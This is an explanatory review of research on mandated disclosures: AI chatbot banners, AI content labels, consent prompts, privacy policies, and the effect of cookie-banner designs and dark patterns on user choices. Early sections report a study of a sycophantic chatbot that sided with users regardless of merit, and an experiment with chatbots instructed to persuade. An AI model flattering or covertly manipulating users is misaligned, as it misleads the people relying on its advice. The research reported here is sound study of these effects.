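# Do mandated AI disclosures, AI labels and consent prompts change anything for users?

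## What the rules ask for and how to tell whether they work

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to tell people something, on the theory that they will then choose better. It requires lenders to state their interest rates and doctors to describe the alternatives to an operation. Recent laws in the European Union, China and many US states extend this duty to AI. They require companies to say when a chatbot is a machine or when software has generated a picture, and related rules require companies to ask before they use people's data. Much of the oldest evidence on whether disclosure makes users understand more or act differently comes from notices unrelated to AI, such as privacy policies and browser warnings.

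In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) placed the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human." above a conversation in which people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a sycophantic chatbot, which took their side whatever the merits. One test of whether the banner works is whether users know they are talking to a machine. Most people who open a chatbot on purpose already know this, so the banner could pass that test with nearly everyone and change nothing. A stricter test is whether users treat the advice with more reserve. A still stricter one is whether they handle the quarrel better, which requires some way to judge what handling it better would have meant. A lawyer might answer that the banner works as soon as it is on the screen, because users have a right to know they are talking to an AI.

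### Identity disclosures, labels and consent prompts

The banner is an AI identity disclosure, a statement that the user is talking to an AI system and not a person. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has required providers to design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI (European Commission, *Article 50*). In the United States, the duty comes from state laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with laws on companion chatbots, meaning chatbots for an ongoing social or emotional relationship.

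An AI label is a visible notice, placed on an image, video, audio clip or text, that AI made or altered it. Article 50(4), which has also applied since 2 August 2026, requires organisations and professionals to disclose when they use AI to make a deepfake (a convincing fake of real people, places or events). Article 50(2) requires machine-readable marking, a hidden signal that lets software detect such content. China has its own labelling rules.

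A consent prompt is a screen that asks the user to allow or refuse something before going on. Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, has recognised consent to the use of personal data only where it is free, specific, informed and unambiguous. Companies usually seek that consent with a prompt. The AI Act now uses nearly the same words. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The ban sets a standard for consent but doesn't specify a prompt, so a company that wanted such consent would have to work out how to ask for it.

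Identity disclosures and labels require no action from the user. A consent prompt always produces a click, which is easy to measure but can easily be misread. How to interpret that click depends largely on the default, the outcome that applies if the user does nothing, and on whether the screen contains a dark pattern, an interface design that steers users towards a choice they would not otherwise make. For example, a screen might have a large coloured "Accept" button but make users go through three more screens to refuse. A high acceptance rate on that screen may reflect its design more than what users want.

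### From a notice to a benefit

A notice helps the user only if every step from display to outcome succeeds. The company has to show the notice, and the user has to see and understand it. The notice then has to change what the user believes, the new belief has to change what the user does, and that action has to leave the user better off.

Researchers on persuasion and computer security have proposed longer versions of this chain. The psychologist William McGuire listed twelve steps, from exposure to a message to new habits. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* summarises his scheme as one in which people can't reach a step without passing all the earlier ones. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor adapted the idea to security warnings and distinguished understanding that a warning concerns a danger from knowing what to do about it.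 Cranor therefore recommends that warnings include specific instructions. "This chatbot is AI, not human" includes none, so a user who reads it, believes it and wants to act on it must work out alone what to do.

Losses along such a chain multiply. Some invented numbers show how fast. Suppose that people come across AI-made pictures 1,000 times on a platform, and that the platform labels half of them, which leaves 500 viewings with a label. Half of those viewers notice it (250), and half of the ones who notice it understand it (125). One in five of these acts on it, say by checking the source before sharing. That makes 25 acts out of 1,000 viewings, or 2.5%:

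0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.025

No step looks disastrous on its own, but a regulator who forced the platform to label every picture would raise the result only to 5%. If every viewer also noticed and understood every label, the result would reach only 20%, because four in five people who understand the label do nothing. Not all 25 acts are benefits either, since some of those people will have checked a picture that was harmless.

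The best-known attack on mandated disclosure uses much the same reasoning. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argued that success requires an "impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, by the companies that disclose and by the people who receive the disclosure. They object to the standard package of information that a lawmaker picks in advance and a company hands over, not to the idea that information can help people decide. Even where such disclosure seems to work, they hold, its costs generally far outweigh its benefits. *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, replies to the book that grew out of the article. It argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure very often does seem to work.

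Even a small effect could make a notice worthwhile if the notice has almost no drawbacks and the harm is serious. An effect of 2.5% on a billion viewings is 25 million acts. But the drawbacks are easy to underestimate, because they include the reader's time and the attention that the notice draws away from other, possibly more important, information. The steps in the chain also aren't independent, since the people who notice a label may well be those with most reason to care about it. Cranor warns against reading the sequence as strictly linear, because people skip or repeat steps. The chain is therefore more useful as a checklist for finding where a notice fails than as a forecast of how much it will achieve.

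The shares also change over time as people pay less attention to a notice they have seen many times, an effect called habituation or warning fatigue. Cranor places notices on a scale from passive ones, which the user can easily ignore, to active ones, which interrupt the task and may block it until the user responds. The chatbot banner is passive and a consent prompt is active. Interruptions get attention, but frequent interruptions about small risks may teach people to ignore similar warnings about large ones, so each new prompt may make the others less effective. A default avoids this problem because it applies equally to people who never notice it. Cranor suggests that when users are unlikely to know which setting suits them, well-chosen defaults may protect most of them better than their own choices would.

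### Aims that need no reaction from the user

A disclosure rule can serve a purpose even if no user ever acts on it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list personal autonomy, human dignity and trust in the information people come across among the purposes of Article 50, alongside informed decisions. On this view, people have a right to know whether they are talking to a human on the phone, whatever they then do with that knowledge. Experiments on behaviour could not refute this view. But a notice that nobody sees, or that everyone misreads, has not informed anyone, so evidence on whether people see and understand notices matters even to someone who cares only about the right.

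Disclosure duties also make enforcement easier. A regulator can prove with a screenshot that a required banner was missing, but would have to establish what a customer believed to prove that a chatbot deceived them. Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* reports that Maine treats a breach of its chatbot disclosure rule as a violation of the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act.

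Disclosure rules can also put pressure on the company. In *Disclosure*, a review of the research, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), all declared supporters of disclosure, concluded that it often has little effect on the people who receive it but a considerable effect on those who must make it. For example, a US rule on hazardous chemicals at work appears to have influenced employers' decisions more than employees'. But an adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel freer to give biased advice because the client has been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

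An AI identity disclosure probably wouldn't put much pressure on a company to change what it offers. A calorie count can embarrass a restaurant into changing a recipe. But a company that openly runs a chatbot has little reason to be embarrassed by disclosing it, and could avoid the disclosure only by hiring a person instead. An AI label on an advertisement or a news article may be more embarrassing.

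These aims are respectable, but they are seldom the only ones lawmakers give. In its press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), the European Commission also promises to reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation". Because a claim of protection is about what happens to users, it needs evidence from users.

### How researchers test a notice

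In a survey experiment, researchers recruit people, usually online, assign them at random to see different versions of a notice or none, and compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference beyond what chance would produce must come from the notice. The design is good at separating one wording from another. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, an experiment from 2026 on political and other persuasion,

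 had three groups that differed only in what they saw about the chatbot. One group in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) saw the Commission's official "AI generated" badge with a banner, another saw a banner saying that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and a control group saw neither. Disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive.

The weakness of survey experiments is that everyone in the treated group gets the notice on a screen with little else to look at. With the invented numbers above, a survey experiment in which every participant noticed and understood the label would report that 20% acted on it, eight times the 2.5% on the platform. Loewenstein and colleagues add that studies of hypothetical choices probably overstate reactions, because saying that one will take precautions is easier than taking them. Ibrahim and colleagues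 used real quarrels and live conversations, but they too measured whether people thought they should apologise, not whether they did. A good result in a survey experiment is therefore best read as near the upper limit of a notice's effect in ordinary use. A failure under such favourable conditions is stronger evidence against a notice than a failure in ordinary use would be.

A field experiment randomises the notice among real users of a live service and records what they do. It covers more of the chain and can run long enough to detect habituation, but researchers struggle to get access. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that social media companies run large experiments all the time but typically don't disclose them, and have let selected academics in only rarely and case by case. Open platforms such as Bluesky partly avoid this problem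 because outsiders can alter feeds and apps themselves.

An audit checks whether companies comply and doesn't study users. Researchers might post a few hundred AI-made pictures and count how many get a label, or open a set of chatbots and look for the banner. This measures only the first factor in the multiplication.

A before-and-after comparison measures how behaviour changed once a rule took effect. It can pick up effects that experiments on users miss, especially changes companies make to their products in response to the rule. But other changes can happen at the same time. According to the European Commission, most of the AI Act's rules started to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day as the transparency duties, so a shift in European users' behaviour that autumn could have several causes. A comparison with users not covered by the rule, such as those in another country, helps if behaviour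 in both groups had been changing in the same way beforehand.

### Reading effect sizes and null results

Studies measure different things on different scales, so researchers often convert their results to an effect size, d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. It means that the average person in the group with the notice scores higher than about 58% of the group without it, compared with 50% if the notice had no effect.

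Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that the smallest effect they would care about was d = 0.15. If answers on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure), that would be a shift of less than a quarter of a point. A common rule of thumb is that an 80% chance of detecting an effect requires 16 divided by d squared people in each group, which is 64 for d = 0.5 and about 710 for d = 0.15. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 per group.

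The plain banner raised people's willingness to repair the quarrel by d = 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.14. The interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. All of it lies below 0.15, the smallest benefit the researchers cared about, so a benefit that large is unlikely. The banner also lowered people's average belief that they were in the right by 0.05, but that interval extended to a reduction of 0.15, so the evidence against a meaningful effect is a little weaker. With 50 people in each group, the interval would have extended about 0.4 in either direction. Even if a study that size had found an effect of exactly zero, the banner could still have worked rather well or done harm.

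## Privacy policies and terms of service

Privacy policies were among the first disclosures on the web, and in the United States they began as a substitute for legislation. In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, feared that new laws would stifle online trade, so it encouraged companies to publish their data practices voluntarily. McDonald and Cranor describe the theory behind this approach in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008). Visitors would read the policies and choose the sites that protected them best, and other companies would have to improve to compete. Privacy laws in the EU and California have since required companies to disclose their data practices, but the theory still depends on people reading the policies.

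### How many people open the terms

The best count of how often people open the terms comes from software licences. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used browsing records from American households that had agreed to let a research company record every web page they visited. Over one month, these households made 120,545 visits to the sites of 66 companies that sold or gave away software online, and they opened the licence agreement in 55 of them, or about one in 2,200. Many of those visitors may never have meant to buy anything, but even among people who had started to pay, only 6 in 3,534 opened it (0.17%).

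Most shoppers who opened a licence didn't read it. They spent a median of 29 seconds on the page, while the average licence was 2,277 words long and would take eight to ten minutes to read. The published version, by Bakos and colleagues (2014), covered 90 companies and again found one or two readers per 1,000 shoppers.

The 2009 count left out companies that make buyers click "I agree" before paying, and a more prominent licence might attract more readers. Marotta-Wurgler tested this in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, following 47,399 households across 81 software sellers. More prominent disclosure made shoppers only about 0.36 percent more likely to view the licence. The study also found that the few who did read it were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided. The second result is the harder one for regulators to address, because a law that made people scroll through a contract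 wouldn't necessarily stop them from buying a program they wanted.

People may open privacy policies a little more often than licences, though the evidence is weaker. *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a Behavioural Insights Team review for the British government, found no comparable field study of how often people open privacy policies. It reports estimates for terms and privacy policies together that range from under 1% to roughly 20%. Some of the estimates come from surveys, in which people probably overstate how often they read such documents. Even so, in a survey of 144 computer security professionals, fewer than 11% in each region said they always read the privacy policies of sites they visited.

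Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About 74% chose a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which takes about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the National Security Agency, and required users to "immediately assign their first-born child" to the company (quoted in Sovern, *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*). Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% missed these clauses.

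The reading times are more informative than the students' acceptance of the clause about giving up a child. The students were joining a network for a class exercise, so they had little at stake, and any who noticed the clause could safely have assumed that no court would enforce it. Still, real money doesn't seem to attract readers either when the offer is inside the document. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* reports that the software company PC Pitstop hid a $1,000 prize in its licence, and nobody claimed it for four months.

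### What it would cost to read everything

Skipping the policy may be sensible. McDonald and Cranor estimated how long Americans would spend if they read the privacy policy of every site they visited, once a year. They measured the policies of 75 popular websites and took 2,514 words as the typical length. At 250 words a minute, one policy takes about ten minutes to read.

The number of sites was harder to pin down. Audience figures for March 2008 gave about 59 different sites a month at work and 112 at home, but nobody had good figures for a whole year. McDonald and Cranor therefore multiplied by 12 and scaled the result down to allow for return visits. They took the scaling factors, 0.66 for work and 0.74 for home, from the way weekly counts related to monthly ones:

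59 × 12 × 0.66 + 112 × 12 × 0.74 ≈ 1,462 sites a year

1,462 × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year

That is 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent an estimated 72 minutes a day online. Lower and higher assumptions about length and number of sites give 181 and 304 hours. (The article's conclusion has 201 hours, which doesn't match its own table. Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, uses 244.)

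McDonald and Cranor estimate the national cost of reading privacy policies at $781 billion a year, about three times what Americans spent online in 2007. This figure is less reliable than their estimate of the hours. They value time at work at twice the average wage and time at home at a quarter of it, so the third of policies that people would read at work accounts for nearly 80% of the cost.

The scaling factors are guesses too, as the researchers more or less admit. But if people really visit only 300 different sites a year, reading the policies would still take 50 hours, more than a working week, so the main conclusion holds even if the estimate is far off. That conclusion is about reading every policy, though. Reading the policy of one service that someone uses every day and trusts with private matters takes only ten minutes, so lack of time can't fully explain why people skip that one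 as well.

### Shorter notices and privacy labels

*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) tested two ways to simplify privacy policies in a survey experiment. One was to follow the "best practices" that regulators and consumer groups recommend for drafting clear notices. The other was a warning box that listed only the practices people would least expect. One of the outcomes was people's willingness to disclose personal information, according to *Privacy Boilerplate* (2015), a blog post on an earlier draft. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2016) reported the study's conclusion that "none of the simplification techniques help inform respondents or affect their behavior."

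Ben-Shahar was hardly a neutral tester, since he had already co-written a book against mandated disclosure. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, the two researchers circulated their paper before collecting any data because they expected readers to distrust a result that matched their views. This makes it harder to dismiss the finding as selective analysis. A notice that fails in a survey, where conditions favour it, will probably also fail on a busy website.

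Earlier research cited by the Behavioural Insights Team suggests that presentation can still improve comprehension of terms and privacy policies. But that doesn't help people who never read them, and Ben-Shahar and Chilton's null result on behaviour is consistent with Marotta-Wurgler's finding that shoppers bought the software anyway.

App stores have gone further and replaced paragraphs with categories. Since December 2020, Apple has shown a short privacy label on each app's page, and Google later added a similar section. People often compare these with the nutrition labels on food. McDonald and Cranor explain that shoppers can't find out the nutrients in a food even by eating it, so a label lets them compare this hidden quality before paying. A privacy label could do the same for data collection, provided that it is accurate.

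However, developers fill in the app labels themselves, and ordinary users can't check them. A laboratory can test whether a food label is accurate, but researchers can observe only some of the data that leaves a phone, and they can't see what the company does with it afterwards. Websites had a similar shortcut around 2000, a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified privacy policies. McDonald and Cranor cite a study which found that companies with the seal typically had less protective policies than companies without it, so visitors who relied on the seal would have done worse than those who ignored it.

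### The general case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think better drafting can't fix disclosure because most of the problem lies outside any single document. Their "trump card" is the sheer number of disclosures people receive. They imagine a man called Chris Consumer who reads every disclosure he encounters in a day, including the warnings on his vitamins and his toaster's cord, a towing company's charges, 3,350 words of terms on a newspaper's website, and a two-page form before a flu shot. By the time he has finished those from an airline and his daughter's soccer league, he has missed more than half of the evening's football game. Lawmakers consider each notice separately, and each seems like a small burden on its own. McDonald and Cranor's estimate of 244 hours quantifies the combined burden for a single type of disclosure.

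Literacy is another obstacle. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite estimates that over 40 million American adults are functionally illiterate and another 50 million are marginally literate, while financial privacy notices require three or four years of college to understand. They argue that plain language offers limited help because technical words express complicated ideas briefly. Replacing those words makes a notice easier to understand but longer, so it takes more time to read.

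They also doubt that people want to make the decisions that disclosure leaves to them. In one study, medical patients scored an average of 80 out of 100 for wanting information, but only 33 for wanting to make the decision. This is good evidence against the idea that people will use disclosures to make their own decisions. But it also shows that the patients strongly wanted to know, which someone who defends disclosure as a right could cite.

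In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good." The harm includes displacing better regulation, because a legislature that has required a notice can say that it has acted.

Much of this case against disclosure rests on long documents about complicated choices, such as mortgages and cancer treatment. These objections have less force against a two-word AI label, which takes almost no time and little literacy to read. The objection that notices accumulate still applies, but it is an argument for fewer notices and doesn't help a lawmaker decide which ones to drop.

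### Can a few careful readers protect everyone else?

Defenders of the fine print say most people don't need to read it. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that if enough customers read the terms and refuse bad ones, a seller who can't tell readers from non-readers will offer good terms to everybody. American courts have relied on this "informed minority" argument when enforcing contracts that hardly anyone had looked at.

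The number of readers needed depends on what good terms cost the seller. Suppose a program sells for $50, copies cost almost nothing to make, and a year of free support costs the seller $10 per copy. Supporting 1,000 buyers would cost $10,000. If two buyers read the licence and leave because it offers no support, the seller loses $100. Offering support pays for itself only if at least 200 of the 1,000 would otherwise leave. The dollar amounts are invented, but Bakos and colleagues used the same 20% ratio of support cost to price, after looking at what software companies charged for support. They concluded that the readers they had found were too few by a factor of about 200.

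Their estimate is rough, and it concerns an expensive term. If a bad clause saves the seller only 0.1% of the price, one customer in 1,000 reading it could in principle protect everyone, but only if the seller can't treat readers differently. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point to a Comcast contract that bound customers to arbitration unless they notified the company that they were opting out, so only those who read the clause could escape it.

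Journalists and consumer groups might read the terms on users' behalf. Bakos and colleagues checked whether shoppers learned about terms this way, using 25 popular review and technology sites. In 148,552 shopping sessions, three shoppers looked at anything about licence terms. This rules out review sites as a common source of advice on terms before a purchase. It is weaker evidence about the effect of bad publicity, which can frighten a company even if no shopper looks anything up.

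Some evidence suggests that companies respond to the fact that customers don't read privacy policies. In *Understanding Privacy Policies*, Marotta-Wurgler found that the average policy complied with only 39% of the guidelines the FTC issued in 2012, and found no evidence that companies had updated their policies in response. But practices varied widely between markets. Adult sites gave the clearest notice and reported less data collection and sharing than other sites, probably because these companies know how their customers would react to a leak. Bakos and colleagues acknowledge that reputation could lead companies to offer better terms even without an informed minority who read them. However, a reassuring policy doesn't prove that a company behaves well.

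Regulators have more power than any other readers of privacy policies. American companies did not originally have to publish a privacy policy, but the FTC brought deception cases against companies that published one and then broke its promises. This enforcement protects even people who have never opened the policy, but it does not stop a company from disclosing an objectionable practice and then carrying it out as disclosed.

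### The privacy policies of AI companies

People have a new reason to care about these documents, because they type things into chatbots that they would never enter into a shopping site. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 successive versions of the privacy policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and other AI developers, up to August 2025. The average length was 3,346 words, which takes about 13 minutes to read at McDonald and Cranor's reading speed. The median policy in 2025 required the reading ability of an advanced university student. Three-quarters of the sentences contained at least one vague word, such as "might" or "sometimes".

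AI companies' policies are only about 5% longer than those of popular software in 2018, which averaged 3,200 words according to a figure cited by Tao and colleagues. Tao and colleagues stress a different comparison, with the average software policy of 2019, which the AI policies exceed by about 54%. That makes AI companies look more unusual than they are. Their policies are also scarcely vaguer than older ones (75% of sentences are vague, against 72% in 2021). The clearer change is that they are harder to read, by about two and a half school grades compared with the 2019 median. Readers may also have to look in several places. Anthropic, for example, had 24 separate help articles bearing on privacy.

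These measurements cover only the texts, so they can't show how many users open the documents. Longer and harder documents probably haven't had more readers than software licences did. Regulators do read them. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over alleged breaches of data protection law, OpenAI added clearer disclosures about training data and new controls for users. People who had never seen the policy could use the controls too, but they still had to find them.

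Anthropic and OpenAI have also introduced AI tools that answer questions about their own lengthy documents. These tools could remove most of the reading time and some of the difficulty, but users would still have to think of the right question and care enough about the answer to change a setting or switch chatbots.

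## Cookie banners and Apple's tracking prompt

Almost everyone who uses the web in Europe has answered a cookie banner. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep a login or a shopping basket working. Others let advertising companies recognise the same person on many sites and record what that person reads and buys, and the banner asks permission for this tracking. Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask nearly the same question in a prompt called App Tracking Transparency (ATT). Most people refuse on Apple's prompt, but when a cookie banner has equally prominent buttons for accepting and refusing, most people who click one of them accept.

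### What EU law asks of a cookie banner

Two EU laws govern cookie banners. The ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a company stores or reads anything on a person's device, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the person has asked for. An online shop can therefore remember a shopper's basket without asking, but it needs consent before letting advertisers track the shopper across other sites. The GDPR sets the standard for that consent.

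*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) explains how courts and regulators have turned the GDPR's standard for consent into design rules. Visitors must do something to agree, such as clicking a button. Continuing to browse or leaving a pre-ticked box ticked does not count. Refusing must be as easy as accepting. The site must name its purposes and every company that will process the data, and must wait for the visitor's answer before setting any tracking cookies.

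Regulators have enforced the rule on refusal with large fines. *Cookiescanner* (2023) mentions a €150 million fine against Google for showing the option to refuse only after visitors clicked through to another screen. The rules on appearance are looser. *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024) reports that the French data protection authority, CNIL, wants the options to accept and refuse on the same screen but has no detailed requirements for button colours.

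### How many banners comply

In September 2019, more than a year after the GDPR took effect, Nouwens and colleagues ran a program that visited the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK. The program could read the banners on 680 of them, all supplied by five consent management platforms, which sell ready-made banners and pass visitors' answers on to advertisers. The researchers checked only three conditions: consent took a deliberate action, refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box was pre-ticked. Of the 680 sites, 11.8% met all three.

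The most common problem was that sites made refusing harder than accepting. Half had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6% had one that was as easy to reach as "accept all". More than half pre-ticked optional boxes. About a third took consent from something other than a click on the banner, such as scrolling or just visiting the site. True compliance was probably below 11.8%, because the program did not check colours, wording or what happened to the data after the click. Nouwens and colleagues cite another study in which 12.3% of 1,426 sites sent advertisers a consent signal before the visitor had made a choice.

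Even visitors offered a fair choice of buttons would have struggled to give informed consent. Among sites that listed the companies receiving data, the median number of companies was 315. Where sites described these companies, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, about three times the length of the typical privacy policy in McDonald and Cranor's study.

These counts predate Google's fine, so European banners may well have improved since. US federal law doesn't require such consent, and *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports that the most common banner there hides the option to reject and treats closing it as acceptance.

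### Position and pre-ticked boxes

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested how much design matters by varying the cookie banner on a German shopping website and recording what 82,890 visitors did. Most visitors came from a search engine looking for product information, and about 85% stayed for less than ten seconds. The study therefore observed people browsing in their usual hurry, which is rarely possible in survey experiments.

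The researchers first moved one banner, with equal "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, around the screen. When it was in the bottom-left corner, 37% of visitors clicked on it, compared with 10% when it was a bar across the bottom and 3% when it was a bar across the top. The corner banner may have got more clicks because it covered the text people were trying to read. Yet of 1,000 banners the researchers examined from popular European sites, 85% were at the top or bottom.

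The next experiment compared nine designs, some of which listed categories of cookies with a box beside each. When the boxes started empty, 2 of the 1,239 people who submitted an answer (0.16%) accepted every category. When the boxes were already ticked, 83.55% did. Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners, gave the researchers records of three million decisions on about 2,000 other websites, which showed a similar gap (5.6% with empty boxes and 98.8% with ticked ones). Those websites had chosen their own designs, so their records are weaker evidence than the experiment, but they make it unlikely that the German shop's results were unusual.

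These percentages leave out everyone who ignored the banner. Among all visitors who saw the pre-ticked boxes, about 30% on phones and 10% on computers accepted everything. A company could truthfully report a consent rate of 84% or of less than 30% from the same banner, depending on whom it counted. Apple's opt-in rates also depend on who is counted.

Visitors mostly chose whatever took the least effort. Almost nobody accepted tracking when that meant ticking boxes one by one, but 72% of those who clicked on the banner with two equal buttons accepted, according to Bielova and colleagues' summary of the study. Visitors who wanted personalised advertisements could have ticked the boxes in a few seconds, and those who objected to tracking could have clicked "Decline".

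In their last experiment, Utz and colleagues found that whether the banner mentioned "cookies" or "your data" made only a small difference, and that adding a link to the privacy policy made no significant difference.

A follow-up survey suggests that many people misunderstand what declining cookies does. When Utz and colleagues asked what would happen if they clicked "Decline", 28 of 94 people expected to lose access to the site and another 17 expected parts of it to stop working. Twelve thought the site would behave just as if they had accepted. Fewer than 1% of the visitors invited to the survey answered it, so the proportions are unreliable. But people who expect to lose access may accept just to read the page, so their click is poor evidence of their attitude to tracking.

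### Removing the "reject" button

Nouwens and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 40 people in the United States installed a browser extension that inserted banners into websites they were visiting anyway. Each person saw eight designs several times. Removing "reject all" from the first screen raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points, while listing the purposes or the companies on that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. People gave the same answers whether or not the banner blocked the page, but they ignored the non-blocking version nearly four times as often.

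Most of the participants were young and university-educated, and many came from a computer science mailing list, so if anything they should have been harder to steer than the average person. Even so, they rarely looked beyond the first screen. The GDPR requires consent to be "specific", but only 17 of their 1,280 answers (1.3%) picked out particular purposes or companies.

Farronato and colleagues ran a larger study with a similar extension, in which American consumers browsed thousands of sites over a week. The extension carried out people's choices wherever it could, so their clicks had real consequences. On a neutral banner, people accepted all cookies 65% of the time on sites the researchers had selected and 61% of the time in their own browsing. Hiding "reject all" reduced rejections by 17.8 percentage points on the selected sites and 9.4 points in people's own browsing. Moving "accept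 all" to the top raised acceptance by at most 3.8 points, and greying out the other buttons raised it by less than 2.

Bielova and colleagues designed their experiment for CNIL, which wanted evidence from French users. They asked 3,947 people to look up facts on three invented online shops that they presented as real. Each participant saw one of six banners on the first shop and the same banner again on the second. On the third, everyone saw the neutral banner. The table shows how many people refused cookies or customised their choice instead of accepting them all, and how many were later satisfied with their first choice.

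| Banner on the first two shops | Refused or customised, first shop | Refused or customised, third shop | Satisfied with first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, equal buttons | 17% | 19% | 54% |
| No "decline" on the first screen | 4% | 10% | 44% |
| "Accept" highlighted | 18% | About the same | 55% |
| "Decline" highlighted | 34% | 30% | 58% |
| Buttons that mention tracking | 47% | 36% | 64% |
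| Traffic-light colours and icons | 38% | 27% | 64% |

Highlighting the "Accept" button on a cookie banner had no effect, perhaps because people click it anyway. Half of the participants who accepted said they did so out of habit. Highlighting "Decline" doubled the share who refused or customised. The most effective change was relabelling the buttons "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked", with the banner's main text left the same.

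At the third shop, earlier banners affected people's answers. Those who had twice seen a banner without a "decline" button were about half as likely to refuse or customise on a neutral one. They reached the third shop within minutes, so this is probably close to the largest effect two earlier banners could have. The result doesn't show how years of such banners have shaped people's habits.

According to Bielova and colleagues, the earlier *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) found no significant effect from the missing refusal button among 228 British users. A sample that small can easily miss a difference of 13 points. Together with the other three experiments, it still leaves strong evidence that hiding refusal raises acceptance, probably by 10 to 20 points in ordinary use.

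Dark patterns also work outside cookie banners. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) told nearly 2,000 Americans that they now had a data protection plan, which would cost money after a free period, and asked whether they wanted to keep it. With plain "accept" and "decline" buttons, 11.3% accepted. A mild dark pattern, which recommended acceptance and replaced "decline" with "other options", raised this to 25.8%. An aggressive version made people go through several more screens before they could refuse, and 41.9% accepted. Only the aggressive version made people angry, so a company has good reason to prefer the mild one. In a second experiment that tested tactics separately, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective.

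### When the design decides the answer

On a French website, the share of visitors who accepted cookies ranged from 53% to 96% depending only on the banner's buttons. Researchers assigned the banners at random, so differences in how visitors felt about tracking can't explain the gap. Consent is hard to call "freely given" when the banner has no "decline" button.

It is less clear which banner best reflects what people want. Bielova and colleagues compared the clicks with a survey in which 31% of participants said they weren't comfortable sharing their data in any way and 52% said they were comfortable, so they expected 31% to 48% to refuse or customise. With the neutral banner, 17% did so, compared with 34% to 47% with the three banners that encouraged refusal. The researchers take this as a sign that those three banners brought choices closer to people's real preferences.

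That inference is reasonable but not secure. The totals could match even if the people who refused were not the ones who wanted to. Participants also answered the survey after seeing the banners, and people often express more concern about privacy than they act on. The wording "Accept to be tracked" itself steers people, and those who saw it were less likely to think the choice was presented with their interests in mind. Better evidence is that when the researchers reminded participants of their first choice, 78% of those who had declined were satisfied with it, compared with 48% of those who had accepted.

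Farronato and colleagues judge preferences by clicks instead, and reach nearly the opposite recommendation. Since most people accept on a neutral banner, they calculate that the best banner would show every option plainly and treat closing it as acceptance. Treating closing as acceptance would break the European rule that consent requires a deliberate action, and it would surprise many users, because 52% of the participants thought that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies. The researchers allow for this mistake in their calculation. But although a neutral banner removes the pressure of the current design, users keep the habits that earlier banners created, and the researchers still count a habitual click on "accept" as a preference.

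Both studies find that banners waste people's time. Participants in the American study spent 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner and visited 53 different sites a week. If every site had a banner and an hour of people's time were worth $36, the average wage, the cost would be:

53 × 7.34 seconds ≈ 389 seconds, or 6.5 minutes a week

6.5 ÷ 60 × $36 ≈ $3.90 a week

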